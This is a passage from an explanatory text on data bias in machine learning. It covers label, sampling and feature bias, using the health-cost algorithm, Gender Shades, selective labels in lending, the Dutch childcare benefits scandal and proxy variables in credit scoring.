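Cost looks plausible as a measure of need because sicker people generally receive more care, but it lacks content validity because it reflects access to care as well as health. It fails the discriminant test because only 18% of the patients the algorithm selected were Black, fewer than expected given their poorer health. It also fails the predictive test because Black and White patients with similar predicted costs had different levels of health.

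These tests require knowledge from outside the label column. The 18% figure is suspicious only to someone who knows how ill the patients were. Agreement between measures can also be misleading. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two crime-prediction tools may produce similar scores because both treat arrests as crimes. They regard validity as a matter of degree, so the tests can strengthen or weaken the case for a label but can't prove it valid.

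### Five sources of error in the target

Need exists whether or not anyone measures it, but some outcomes change because of the decision that a model is supposed to inform. Guerdan and colleagues include this complication in their taxonomy of "target variable bias", which has five sources:

| Source | How it arises | Requires that decisions affect outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the intended one | No |
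| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcomes | Yes |
| Selective labels | Outcomes are visible only for people who received a certain decision | Yes |
| Selection bias | People's characteristics influenced past decisions, so some groups are over- or underrepresented | Yes |
| Confounding | Something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome | Yes |

Some invented figures show how intervention effects work. Suppose that 100 very ill patients all join a care-management programme and that 20 later need emergency treatment. Without the programme, 60 would have needed it. A model trained on these records learns that such patients have a risk of 20%. It then ranks them below moderately ill patients who received no extra help and had a risk of 30%. If the hospital follows this ranking, it will withdraw help from the people who benefited most. No label is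 wrong, but each one records what happened with help, while the hospital wants to know what would happen without it. If one group joined the programme more often than the other, the distortion would differ by group and would be label bias. (Obermeyer and colleagues ran checks to rule out a large effect of this kind on their health measures.)

This taxonomy classifies the effects of decisions in detail but the origins of measurement error only coarsely. A manager's prejudiced review, the use of cost to measure need and an annotator's mistake would all count as outcome measurement error. Selective labels and selection bias concern who appears in the data, so they also belong under sampling bias.

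Guerdan and colleagues divide the construction of a model into two steps:

Ŷ* = F_m(X, Z_r, D, Y)

Ŷ = F_p(X)

The measurement step, F_m, estimates the intended outcome from features X, past decisions D, the recorded label Y and any information Z_r, such as race, that is available during development but not when the algorithm is used. The prediction step, F_p, learns to predict this estimate from the features. The health algorithm's measurement step set need equal to cost. The manufacturer's revision replaced that step but kept the prediction step's features and training process.

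Developers usually check a model on held-out data, examples they kept out of training. This can test F_p but not F_m, because the held-out examples don't contain Y* either. Guerdan and colleagues recommend alternatives, including the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from Alexandra Chouldechova and others. In this test, developers imagine a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. For example, a perfect forecast of health costs would still underestimate the needs of Black patients.

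### Why the data rarely reveal label bias

The recorded success rate in group a has two parts, favourable labels that people merited and favourable labels that they did not:

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, A = a) × P(Y* = 1 | A = a) + P(Y = 1 | Y* = 0, A = a) × P(Y* = 0 | A = a)

An analyst can observe the left side of the equation, but the right side contains three unknowns: the true success rate and the chances of a favourable label for people who do and do not merit one. If 40 of 120 women have favourable labels, 40 may have deserved them, or 60 may have and the raters marked down 20, or 30 may have and the raters were generous to 10 others. Adding features doesn't solve the problem, because the same equation holds separately for each combination of features. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) therefore has to assume how the true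 and biased labels are related before it can correct anything.

The analyst can still calculate how much bias a given conclusion requires. The recorded rate for men was one half. If women's true rate was also one half, and nobody received an undeserved favourable label, the raters must have denied a favourable label to one third of the women who deserved one. People who know the company can judge whether that is plausible.

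Standard fairness checks would not have exposed the bias in the health algorithm. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients at each score. A demographic parity check would even have suggested a bias in favour of Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. The bias became visible only when Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores to medical records.

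Those records were probably imperfect too, because a diagnosis usually requires a visit to a doctor and Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94). If their illnesses were more likely to go undiagnosed, the true gap in health was larger than the study reported. The number of diagnosed illnesses is therefore also a stand-in for need, though a better one than cost. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Hinnefeld and Mammo, 2018) describes label bias as extremely hard to detect when the groups' true rates differ.

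### Labels from people and language models

Developers increasingly use language models to label data, and the models' errors may differ by demographic group. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared models' labels with those of human annotators and found no consistent or substantial bias towards any group. Disagreement among the human annotators was the best predictor of disagreement between a model and a person.

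*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports similar results for three datasets. It counts an error whenever a model's label differs from an individual annotator's. The largest gap was in the CSC dataset, where the error rate was 0.38 for Black annotators and between 0.23 and 0.30 for other ethnic groups. None of the 21 tests for a difference between groups was significant after correcting for the number of tests, which lowered the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.002. The tests could have missed real gaps, because the analysis included groups with as few as 30 annotations, and an error rate of 0.38 in a group that small has a margin of error of about 0.17.

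Both studies group the annotators rather than the people the labels describe, so they measure whose opinions the models reproduce, not annotator error as defined above. A model could agree equally well with Black and White annotators and still misjudge comments by Black authors, especially if both groups of annotators make the same mistake. Comparing a model's labels with human labels can't reveal a prejudice that the model and the annotators share. A more direct test would give a model the same comment several times, change only the information given about the author, and check whether the label changes.

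For some tasks it is unclear what counts as an error. People may disagree about whether a comment is offensive because they have different values, in which case there may be no single Y*. A developer then has to decide whose judgement the label should represent before measuring how far a person or model departs from it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's criteria to a related problem, the use of language models to judge the quality of text. By those criteria, a model's judgement is also a measurement of a construct, and its agreement with human judgements is evidence of validity only if the human judgements are valid.

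## Sampling bias: missing groups and selective inclusion

A dataset can be biased even if every label in it is correct, because the wrong people are in it. Sampling bias is a mismatch between who is in the data and who should be. It can arise in three situations:

- A group is rarer in the data than in the population.
- A group is small in the population, so even a perfect sample contains few of its members.
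- Inclusion in the data depends on both group and outcome.

Some invented figures show the difference. In each case below, half of the minority succeeds in reality, and the dataset has 1,000 rows.

| Situation | Minority's share of the population | Minority rows | Successes in those rows | Recorded success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer in the data than in the population | 20% | 20 | 10 | 50% | ±22 points |
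| Small even in a perfect sample | 2% | 20 | 10 | 50% | ±22 points |
| Inclusion depends on group and outcome | 20% | 200 | 50 | 25% | ±6 points |

Two datasets of 1,000 rows, each with 20 rows from a minority group, are equally uninformative about that group but may need different corrections. If the group makes up 20% of the population, a properly drawn sample would contain about 200 of its members, so the sampling needs to be fixed. If it makes up 2%, the sample is already properly drawn, and the developer needs either a much larger sample or deliberate over-sampling of the group.

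When inclusion depends on both group and outcome, the minority has its full share of rows and the margin of error is small, but the recorded rate is half the true rate. Collecting ten times as much data in the same way would narrow the margin to ±2 points without correcting the rate. In the other two cases, it would narrow the margin to ±7 points around the true rate.

Favier and colleagues describe outcome-dependent selection, which they call selection bias, in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

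P_D(Y = 1 | X, A = a) / P_D(Y = 0 | X, A = a) = δ_a × P(Y = 1 | X, A = a) / P(Y = 0 | X, A = a)

The factor δ_a is the chance that a successful member of group a enters the data, divided by the same chance for an unsuccessful member. In the example, 5% of the minority's successful members and 15% of its unsuccessful members enter the data, so δ is 1/3. True odds of success of 1 to 1 become 1 to 3 in the data, a success rate of 25%. For a group that is merely underrepresented, δ is 1 and the odds stay correct. If both groups have the same δ and it differs from 1, both success rates are wrong, but the ratio between the groups' odds is still correct. The formula assumes that, given group and outcome, other features don't affect inclusion.

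Counting the members of each group will not reveal this problem. Hinnefeld and colleagues created it deliberately in records of 129,993 Americans, each with a score for how likely the person was to sign up for a state agency's services. They kept every Black person, 80% of the White people who scored at least 0.5, and 20% of the other White people. The expected result follows from their counts:

| | Before selection | After selection |
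|---|---|---|
| Black people's share of the data | 8.2% | 14.5% |
| Black people with high scores | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| White people with high scores | 54.1% | 82.5% |

Black people became better represented, while the gap between the groups grew from 42 points to 70.

### Representation bias in a perfect sample

In statistics, selection bias means that the distribution of the data, P_D, differs from that of the actual population, P. Suresh and Guttag write this as D(P_D ‖ P) > 0, where D is a measure of divergence that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Representation bias, their term for too few examples from some part of the population, can be present even when D is zero. A group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of a perfectly representative sample, and the model will probably still be less reliable for that group.

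A dataset can be biased under one definition and not the other because selection bias concerns proportions, while a model's uncertainty about a group depends largely on how many people from that group are in the data. A group that makes up 5% of a dataset has 50 people if there are 1,000 rows and 50,000 if there are a million. Proportions can matter too, since a simple model that minimises total error will fit the other 95% first. Calling a perfect sample biased therefore implies a reference distribution other than the population's, one with enough members of every group to learn from.

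Equal numbers of examples from each group might not be enough either. Chen and colleagues point out that a gap in variance can also arise because one group's features are more varied than the other's. The more varied group then needs more examples to reach the same reliability.

Small samples may also push predictions in one direction. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (2023) describes a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. In the data, 11% of women and 30% of men earned that much, but the model predicted 8% of women and 26% of men, a larger relative drop for women. The paper attributes this to rare combinations of features, each with few examples. But a yes-or-no model tends to underpredict any outcome that is uncommon and hard to predict, however much data it has, so this example alone doesn't show how much of the drop is due to sample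 size.

Representation bias can involve selective inclusion as well as small groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of data from smartphone apps, which underrepresent older and poorer people. They also cite medical data that exist only for patients whose condition seemed serious enough for further screening. Those patients are probably more likely to have the disease, so their inclusion depends on the outcome. An analyst who finds representation bias still has to check whether the group's recorded success rate is right.

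### The geography of photographs

Researchers trained many early image-recognition systems on ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled photographs. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and accompanying text to identify which countries the pictures in ImageNet and a similar collection, Open Images, came from. They could identify the country for about 2 million of the 9 million pictures in Open Images, and for a smaller share of the 14 million in a full ImageNet release.

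| Country | Share of located ImageNet pictures | Share of located Open Images pictures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 45% | over 32% |
| India | 2.1% | 2% |
| China | 1% | 1% |

India and China each have more than a sixth of the world's people.

The researchers then tested two publicly available models, one trained on each collection. They asked workers in Hyderabad, India, to find web images of their own communities that matched certain labels. They also gathered pictures of people, such as bridegrooms and police officers, from 15 countries. Both models were much less likely to recognise the bridegrooms from Hyderabad than those in the standard test images. The ImageNet model often labelled them "chain mail", a kind of armour. Strangely, the researchers found that the faces in these pictures, rather than the clothes, had influenced the model most.

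The model trained on Open Images gave high confidence scores to most photos of American bridegrooms, but its scores for photos of bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan varied widely. For some other categories, results were similar across countries. Poor performance accompanied underrepresentation, but the study did not retrain a model with more pictures from India or Pakistan, so it does not show how much of the poor performance underrepresentation caused.

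The test images also had a sampling problem. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that they and the workers found the images with tools that rely partly on image classifiers. Pictures that such classifiers fail to recognise were probably less likely to enter the test, which would make the models look better than they are.

Whether ImageNet was flawed depends on its purpose. Shankar and colleagues observe that its creators designed it for specific uses, and that problems may arise when people adopt it for others.

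### Face analysis by sex and skin type

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Some existing test collections included few darker-skinned women, such as IJB-A, which had only 22 among its 500 people. A single mistake would therefore change the error rate for that group by 4.5 percentage points. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* shows that such small counts distort fairness measures, especially when the groups differ greatly in size.

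Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their high proportions of women in parliament and their range of skin colours. A dermatologist assigned skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as darker. About 270 of the people were darker-skinned women. In April and May 2017 the researchers ran programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on the portraits:

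| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Reporting error rates separately by sex and skin type would have understated the problem for darker-skinned women. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of them, compared with 21.3% of all women and 16.5% of all darker-skinned people.

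The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so image quality could have explained the gap. To check, the researchers separately analyzed the 437 South Africans, a group with high-quality portraits and many people of both lighter and darker skin. The gap remained in this group, where Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

The study is often cited as evidence of the effects of underrepresentation in training data, but the companies did not disclose their training data. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may correlate with facial shapes or ways of displaying gender that were rarer in those data. That is plausible, but their experiment measured the errors without testing what caused them.

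Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The programs of Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named, did much worse, misclassifying 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women respectively. The improvement shows that most of the original error was avoidable. It is weaker evidence of improvement on faces in general, because the companies knew by then which portraits the researchers used.

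### Sample size and underrepresentation as separate biases

The term "sampling bias" often covers both a dataset that is too small and one with the wrong proportions. *Shedding light on underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in machine learning* (2023) separated the two, and Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origins of Sampling Bias*, developed the distinction further. Both definitions compare gaps between groups, such as the difference in equal opportunity, averaged over models trained on many samples:

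- sample size bias = gap with a small sample − gap with a large sample
- underrepresentation bias = gap with skewed proportions − gap with the population's proportions, at the same total size

These quantities measure the effect on a model, whereas most taxonomies define a type of bias by what is wrong with the data. Either quantity can be negative, meaning the faulty sample makes the model look fairer.

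This happened in their experiments on three standard datasets. To study strong inequality, the researchers made a version of the Adult income data in which 90% of men and 10% of women had the favourable outcome. Models trained on small samples of this data had smaller gaps between men and women than models trained on large samples. The distortion reached 0.38 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap, but almost vanished when both groups had a success rate of 50%. The researchers found that models trained on few rows made little use of sex and so had not yet learned the inequality. Severe underrepresentation also reduced the gap in unequal data, but increased it when the groups' outcomes were equal.

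In another experiment, using the Dutch census, researchers kept 100 men in the training data and raised the number of women from 2 to 100. The gap between men and women grew on almost every measure when they drew the women at random, but shrank when they added only women with the favourable outcome. The random draws made the data reflect a population with unequal outcomes more accurately, much as the hiring engineer's extra rows reproduced his raters' judgements. Adding only successful women is outcome-dependent selection in the opposite direction. It makes sense if the recorded inequality is wrong or unjust, but otherwise it introduces a bias.

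Zhioua and colleagues warn that methods for reducing unfairness work poorly on small or skewed samples, but their results are more mixed. Reweighing, which weights the rows so that label and group become independent, needed a fairly large sample, but it kept the gap between groups near zero even when one group was extremely rare. A method that constrained training widened the gap in the same conditions. Underrepresentation may also matter less than its prominence suggests, since *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found that it often had little effect.

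### How people come to be missing

Other researchers classify sampling bias by how it arises. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) includes self-selection, as in an online survey about computer use, and survivorship, as when someone judges a bank's investment skill only by the funds it still runs. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, by Mehrabi and colleagues, mentions UK Biobank, a large genetic dataset in which researchers found signs that volunteers were healthier than the general population.

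The name of a sampling bias does not show whether it distorts a group's success rate or only leaves the group with too few members. Survivorship bias distorts the recorded rate in fund data, for example, because failed funds tend to close and drop out. Self-selection also distorts the rate if people's reason for taking part is related to the outcome, as health is in a medical study. If they volunteer for unrelated reasons, a group may have too few members but still have the right success rate.

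### Selective labels

The selective labels problem arises when a decision determines whether an outcome becomes known. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it lends to them, and a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases them. Guerdan and colleagues list this problem among their sources of error in the target. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) credits two research groups, led by Jon Kleinberg and Himabindu Lakkaraju, with formalising it in 2017.

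If Y* is the outcome and D = 1 means that the person received the loan or was released, a model trained on the known outcomes learns

P(Y* = 1 | X, D = 1) instead of P(Y* = 1 | X).

Suppose 200 loan applicants have identical recorded features. A loan officer approves everyone in group A, but in group B approves only people with excellent reference letters, which the bank doesn't record.

| | Group A | Group B |
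|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 100 | 40 |
| Approved and repaid | 80 | 38 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 0 | 42 |
| Recorded repayment rate | 80% | 95% |
| True repayment rate | 80% | 80% |

The officer treated group B more harshly, which made the group's record look better. The police who stopped older women only when they were swerving made that group's record look worse, because they selected for bad outcomes. Knowing that a group faced discrimination is therefore not enough to predict the direction of the error.

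If the letters had nothing to do with repayment, about 32 of the 40 approved applicants in group B would have repaid. The recorded rate would be right, and the only problem would be that the group had fewer rows. Selective labels can thus cause outcome-dependent selection if the decision-maker used relevant information that is missing from the data, or just underrepresentation if not.

Treating missing outcomes as observed ones can make the bias worse. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes the recorded outcome as Y = D × Y*, where Y* = 1 means a default or misconduct before trial. Applicants whom the bank refused have D = 0, so they are recorded as Y = 0, the same value as borrowers who repaid. A model trained on these zeros as if they were real outcomes will learn that refused applicants never default.

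Lenders have often left rejected applicants out of the data, which credit researchers call the "known good-bad" approach. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing a model this way can be highly misleading, particularly for measures of fairness, because the lender will use the model on all applicants.

In group B, 38 people repaid and 60 outcomes are unknown, so the data alone show only that the true repayment rate is between 38% and 98%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under two assumptions. The first, which the loan officer's letters violate, is that people with known outcomes do not differ from others with the same recorded features. The second is that people with any combination of features have some chance of approval.

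*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reviews several ways to learn about the missing outcomes of people who were detained or refused. Where courts assign cases almost at random, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Outcomes for defendants whom only the lenient judges release therefore show what would have happened to some of those whom strict judges detain. A lender can also approve some applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay, at the risk of losing money.

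Another method fills in the missing outcomes. If several experts consistently reject a kind of case, the analyst assumes that the outcome would have been bad. This is reasonable when the experts share good information, but if they share a prejudice, the filled-in labels will reflect it, and the sampling problem becomes label bias.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Favier and colleagues illustrate selection bias with a Dutch scandal. By their account, the tax administration used a system to choose which childcare benefit recipients to audit. Thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud and had to return the money. The system disproportionately affected people without Dutch nationality, whom its model rated as higher risk. Favier and colleagues say the model's training data came from a register called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, and they cite an analysis which found that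 this register relied heavily on tips from citizens.

Favier and colleagues present all this as established, but their diagnosis of selection bias is an inference. They think it plausible that Dutch citizens were more likely to report a foreigner who committed fraud than a Dutch person who did the same, but they offer no figures on who reported whom. If they are right, the data would overrepresent fraudulent foreigners and underrepresent fraudulent Dutch people.

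A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are 10,000 foreign and 10,000 Dutch recipients, and 100 people in each group commit fraud. Tips bring half of the foreigners who commit fraud into the register but only a tenth of the Dutch people who do, along with 1% of the honest people in each group. The register then contains 50 fraudulent and 99 honest foreigners, and 10 fraudulent and 99 honest Dutch people. The fraud rate in the register is 34% for foreigners and 9% for Dutch people, although the true rate is 1% in both groups.

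This calculation assumes that somebody investigated each tip and recorded the result correctly. If the register treated unchecked tips as evidence of fraud, an honest parent reported by a hostile neighbour would have been mislabelled, which is label bias. To distinguish this from sampling bias, an analyst would need to know how many tips investigators confirmed and to check a random sample of recipients for unreported fraud.

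## Feature bias: missing attributes, unequal measurement and proxies

A dataset with the right people and the right labels can still be biased in its features, the columns a model uses to make predictions. A relevant attribute may be missing, a recorded feature may be less accurate for one group, or a feature may be a proxy for the protected attribute. In the definitions below, U is an unrecorded attribute, X* is the true value of a feature and X is its recorded value.

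- A missing attribute helps to determine the outcome among people with the same recorded features: P(Y | X, U) ≠ P(Y | X). It distorts comparisons between groups if such people also differ in U by group: P(U | X, A = 0) ≠ P(U | X, A = 1).
- Unequal measurement gives people with the same true value different recorded values depending on group: P(X | X* = x, A = 0) ≠ P(X | X* = x, A = 1) for some x.
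- A proxy feature changes the probability that a person belongs to a group: P(A = 1 | X = x) ≠ P(A = 1) for some x.

The main taxonomies cover these faults unevenly:

| Fault | Name of the type | Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing attribute | Incomplete data | Calders and Žliobaitė |
| | Granularity | Barocas and Selbst |
| | Omitted variable | Mehrabi and colleagues |
| | Missing features | ISO/IEC |
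| Unequal measurement | Measurement | Suresh and Guttag, Mehrabi and colleagues, NIST |
| Proxy feature | Proxies | Barocas and Selbst |
| | Algorithmic focus | Danks and London |

Calders and Žliobaitė treat proxies as a consequence of incomplete data, while *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* treats them as a separate type of data bias. Calders and Žliobaitė have no category for unequal measurement.

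### Omitted-variable bias

In omitted-variable bias, a statistical model attributes part of a missing attribute's effect to group because the two are related. Žliobaitė's invented salary data, which showed what happens when an analyst deletes immigrant status, also show what happens when education is missing. An analyst who knows only who is an immigrant gets

salary = 1,660 − 760 × immigrant

Once the analyst adds education, the coefficient on group shrinks to the penalty that employers actually apply:

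salary = 1,000 + 100 × years of education − 500 × immigrant

The extra 260 comes from education. Immigrants in the data have 2.6 years less of it on average, and each year is worth 100. With one missing attribute,

coefficient on group = true effect of group + effect of the attribute × difference in its average between groups

The bias can also hide discrimination. If immigrants had five more years of education than natives on average, the two terms would cancel, and the analyst would find no difference in pay.

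Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, give the example of loan officers who consider applicants' payment history. If payment history correlates with race but isn't in the data, a regression can suggest discrimination where there is none. They expect omitted-variable bias in most studies, because analysts can rarely record everything relevant to a decision and most of what is missing is at least weakly related to group membership.

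Adding every available column can cause the opposite error, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high school diploma for promotion, which drastically reduced the number of eligible Black employees. The US Supreme Court found in 1971 that the requirement had little relation to job performance. A regression that controlled for education would have hidden the harm, because the diploma requirement was what excluded Black employees.

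Jung and colleagues use all the columns, but only to estimate how qualified or risky each person is. They then compare how decision-makers treated people from different groups with the same estimated risk. They applied this method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011 and found that officers searched Black and Hispanic people for weapons more often than white people with the same estimated chance of carrying one. The gap was substantially larger than in a regression that controlled for every available feature. The method depends on a trustworthy outcome, such as whether a search found a weapon. If the outcome were a supervisor's prejudiced rating, the people the supervisor underrated would look less qualified, and the comparison would hide the prejudice.

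### Features that are less accurate for one group

Public agencies in the United States often predict risks from administrative records, which are more complete for people who rely on public services. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024) study the resulting bias in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*. An agency may have medical claims for families with public insurance but not for families with private insurance. A privately insured parent who sees a therapist then has zero visits on record, just like a parent who never went. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that, for this reason, a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, unfairly targets low-income families.

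In one model, the recorded value is X = X* × ξ, where X* is the true value and ξ is 1 if that value reaches the records and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that ξ is 1 depends on group.

Some invented figures show the effect. Suppose that an agency assesses 100 families with public insurance and 100 with private insurance. In each group, 50 families made four mental health visits last year and have a 30% risk of a crisis, while the other 50 made none and have a 10% risk. The agency sees only the publicly funded visits. Its model correctly predicts 30% for the 50 families with four recorded visits. For the 150 families with none on record, it predicts the average:

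(50 × 10% + 50 × 10% + 50 × 30%) / 150 ≈ 16.7%

If the agency investigates every family above 20%, it will investigate half of the publicly insured families and none of the others, although the two groups are equally at risk.

Each recorded visit now adds 3.3 percentage points to the predicted risk, but each real visit adds 5. Akpinar and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, the coefficient of an under-reported feature shrinks towards zero if its true distribution is the same in both groups. The model gives more weight to any correlated features that are fully recorded.

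The error enters once in training and again when the model receives a new family's record. An agency that learned the true relationship would predict a 10% risk for every privately insured family, which is even further from the truth for the 50 at high risk. In experiments by Akpinar and colleagues, using the true relationship also sometimes led to larger disparities than using the one learned from faulty data.

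Deleting a badly recorded feature creates omitted-variable bias instead. In census data from California, women worked about 35 hours a week on average and men about 40. A model that left out working hours put too many women and too few men among the people with the highest predicted incomes.

Incomplete records don't always favour the better-off. Patients with poor access to health care may miss diagnostic tests, so a model could underestimate how ill they are. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) defines feature error by its effect on such a disadvantaged group, where a given score counts as weaker evidence that a member is qualified than it should.

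### Missing values

The agency's records don't distinguish a family with no visits from one whose visits went unrecorded. Other datasets mark each gap, for instance with "unknown", so analysts can at least see who lacks a value. They still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose that a bank has 100 male and 100 female customers, and that income is missing for 10 of the men and 40 of the women. Each common response creates a different bias:

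| Response to the gaps | Result | Type of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Delete incomplete rows | 90 men and 60 women remain, so women's share falls from 50% to 40% | Underrepresentation |
| Fill in the average income | 40% of women have an invented income, but only 10% of men | Unequal measurement |
| Add a column that marks the gaps | 40 of the 50 marked customers are women | Proxy feature |

Filling in missing values is called imputation. *What is Data Mining and How Does It Work?* recommends values that leave the overall distribution undisturbed, but these can still distort the distribution within a group. If women earn less than men at this bank, drawing the missing values at random from everyone's recorded incomes would overstate women's incomes. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) reports that rows with missing values are usually fairer than the rest, so an analyst who instead deletes them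 may be discarding some of the least biased data.

Whether an analyst can recover a feature's true distribution depends on why values are missing. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) represents missingness as a separate variable in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. If incomes are missing purely by chance, the recorded incomes show the true distribution. If income itself affects whether it is missing, because poorer people leave the question blank, no amount of data collected in the same way will reveal that distribution.

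Most of their analysis concerns whole missing rows, such as those of loan applicants whom a bank refused. Suppose that an algorithm made the past decisions from recorded features alone, and that the protected attribute has no direct effect on repayment. With enough data on approved applicants, a developer can then estimate how likely people with given features are to repay, P(Y | X), but not how common those features are among all applicants, P(X). Equalising approval rates across groups in these data may therefore fail to achieve demographic parity among real applicants.

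If human loan officers also relied on something unrecorded that directly affects repayment, such as a reference letter, the analyst can't correct for missing rows without that attribute. Goel and colleagues show that even P(Y | X, A) is then unrecoverable, however many rows the bank has.

### Whether a proxy is a bias

In the insurance example, gender was a proxy for driving style, which was not recorded. The debate over proxies, however, is mostly about features that reveal the protected attribute itself. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, adopts an earlier definition of a feature's proxy capacity as the extent to which it can be used to recreate the protected attribute. Sometimes only a few of a feature's values reveal the attribute. Calders and Žliobaitė observe that the marital statuses "wife" and "husband" reveal a person's sex, but "divorced" does not.

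Average measures such as correlation can miss such values, so Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, looks for the set of values R with the highest share of group members. A feature is a proxy if

P(A = 1 | X in R) ≥ T, where T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times as common the values in R must be among members as among other people. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. Applying the 95% threshold to the smaller group would require values 614 times as common among its members as among other people, so many strong proxies would be missed.

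Under a narrower definition, which Sharma attributes to the US Federal Reserve, a feature is a proxy only if it predicts the outcome solely through its association with the group. A postcode that reveals ethnicity but also indicates property prices could be a proxy by Sharma's test but not by this definition.

A hypothetical bank shows why the difference matters. It has 100 applicants from the North district, 90 of them in the majority group, and 100 from the South, 90 of them in a minority group. Its model uses only an applicant's district to predict the chance that loan officers would label the applicant creditworthy.

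| Situation | Score in the North | Score in the South | Majority's average score | Minority's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels; 60% of each group is creditworthy in both districts | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| As above, but officers reject half of the creditworthy minority applicants | 57% | 33% | 54.6% | 35.4% |
| Correct labels; a factory closure has cut the true rate in the South to 40% for both groups | 60% | 40% | 58% | 42% |

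District predicts group equally well in all three situations. It does no harm when everyone's prospects are the same and the labels are correct, but when the officers are prejudiced, it lets the model reproduce much of their prejudice without data on anyone's group. This is the main argument for treating proxies as a bias. Deleting the district would give everyone a score of 45%, which would close the gap but still underestimate the creditworthy share of both groups.

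After the factory closure, the groups' scores differ by 16 points, but each district's score is right for both groups living there. Deleting the district would give everyone a score of 50%, so the bank would reject some good customers in the North and lend to more people in the South who can't repay. This supports the view that a proxy is not itself a bias. The correlation between district and group may accurately reflect where people live, so the data need not misrepresent the population. In the case of the prejudiced officers, the bias is in the labels.

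One good reply is that the correlation is itself a historical bias if the reference distribution is a society without residential segregation. Another is that a proxy can be unfair to individuals even when the labels are correct. A resident of the South who never worked at the factory gets the same 40% as a neighbour who lost a job there, much as the calm male driver paid for the aggressive ones. But adding a column for current employment would help that resident more than deleting the district would.

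*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that policymakers may expect developers to find and eliminate strong proxies. Sharma proposes adjusting a proxy instead. For example, the length of a credit history helps predict repayment but may reveal age. A lender could trim its values to hide age while keeping some of the useful information. The general method is to train a second model that corrects each person's value so that group members are not too strongly concentrated in any set of values. This model needs the protected attribute only during training.

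### Fairness through unawareness

Fairness through unawareness is the idea that a model can't discriminate by an attribute it never receives. It fails when proxies remain, as with the postal codes that reproduced every decision in the lending table. Deleting proxies one by one may not help either, because a combination of features, such as someone's browsing history, can reveal gender when no single feature does. *How big data is unfair* points out that machine learning is appealing because it can infer absent attributes from present ones, and that nothing prevents an algorithm from inferring race or gender this way.

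Equal outcomes don't prove that a model treats groups alike. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes a model that favours a group through one feature and disadvantages it through another, so that the effects cancel out in the totals. Its proposed check trains a second model to predict the protected attribute from explanations of the first model's decisions. If the second model predicts better than chance, that counts as proof of unequal treatment. This standard is so strict that the bank's model would fail it after the factory closure, even with correct labels, because district affects the scores and reveals group membership.

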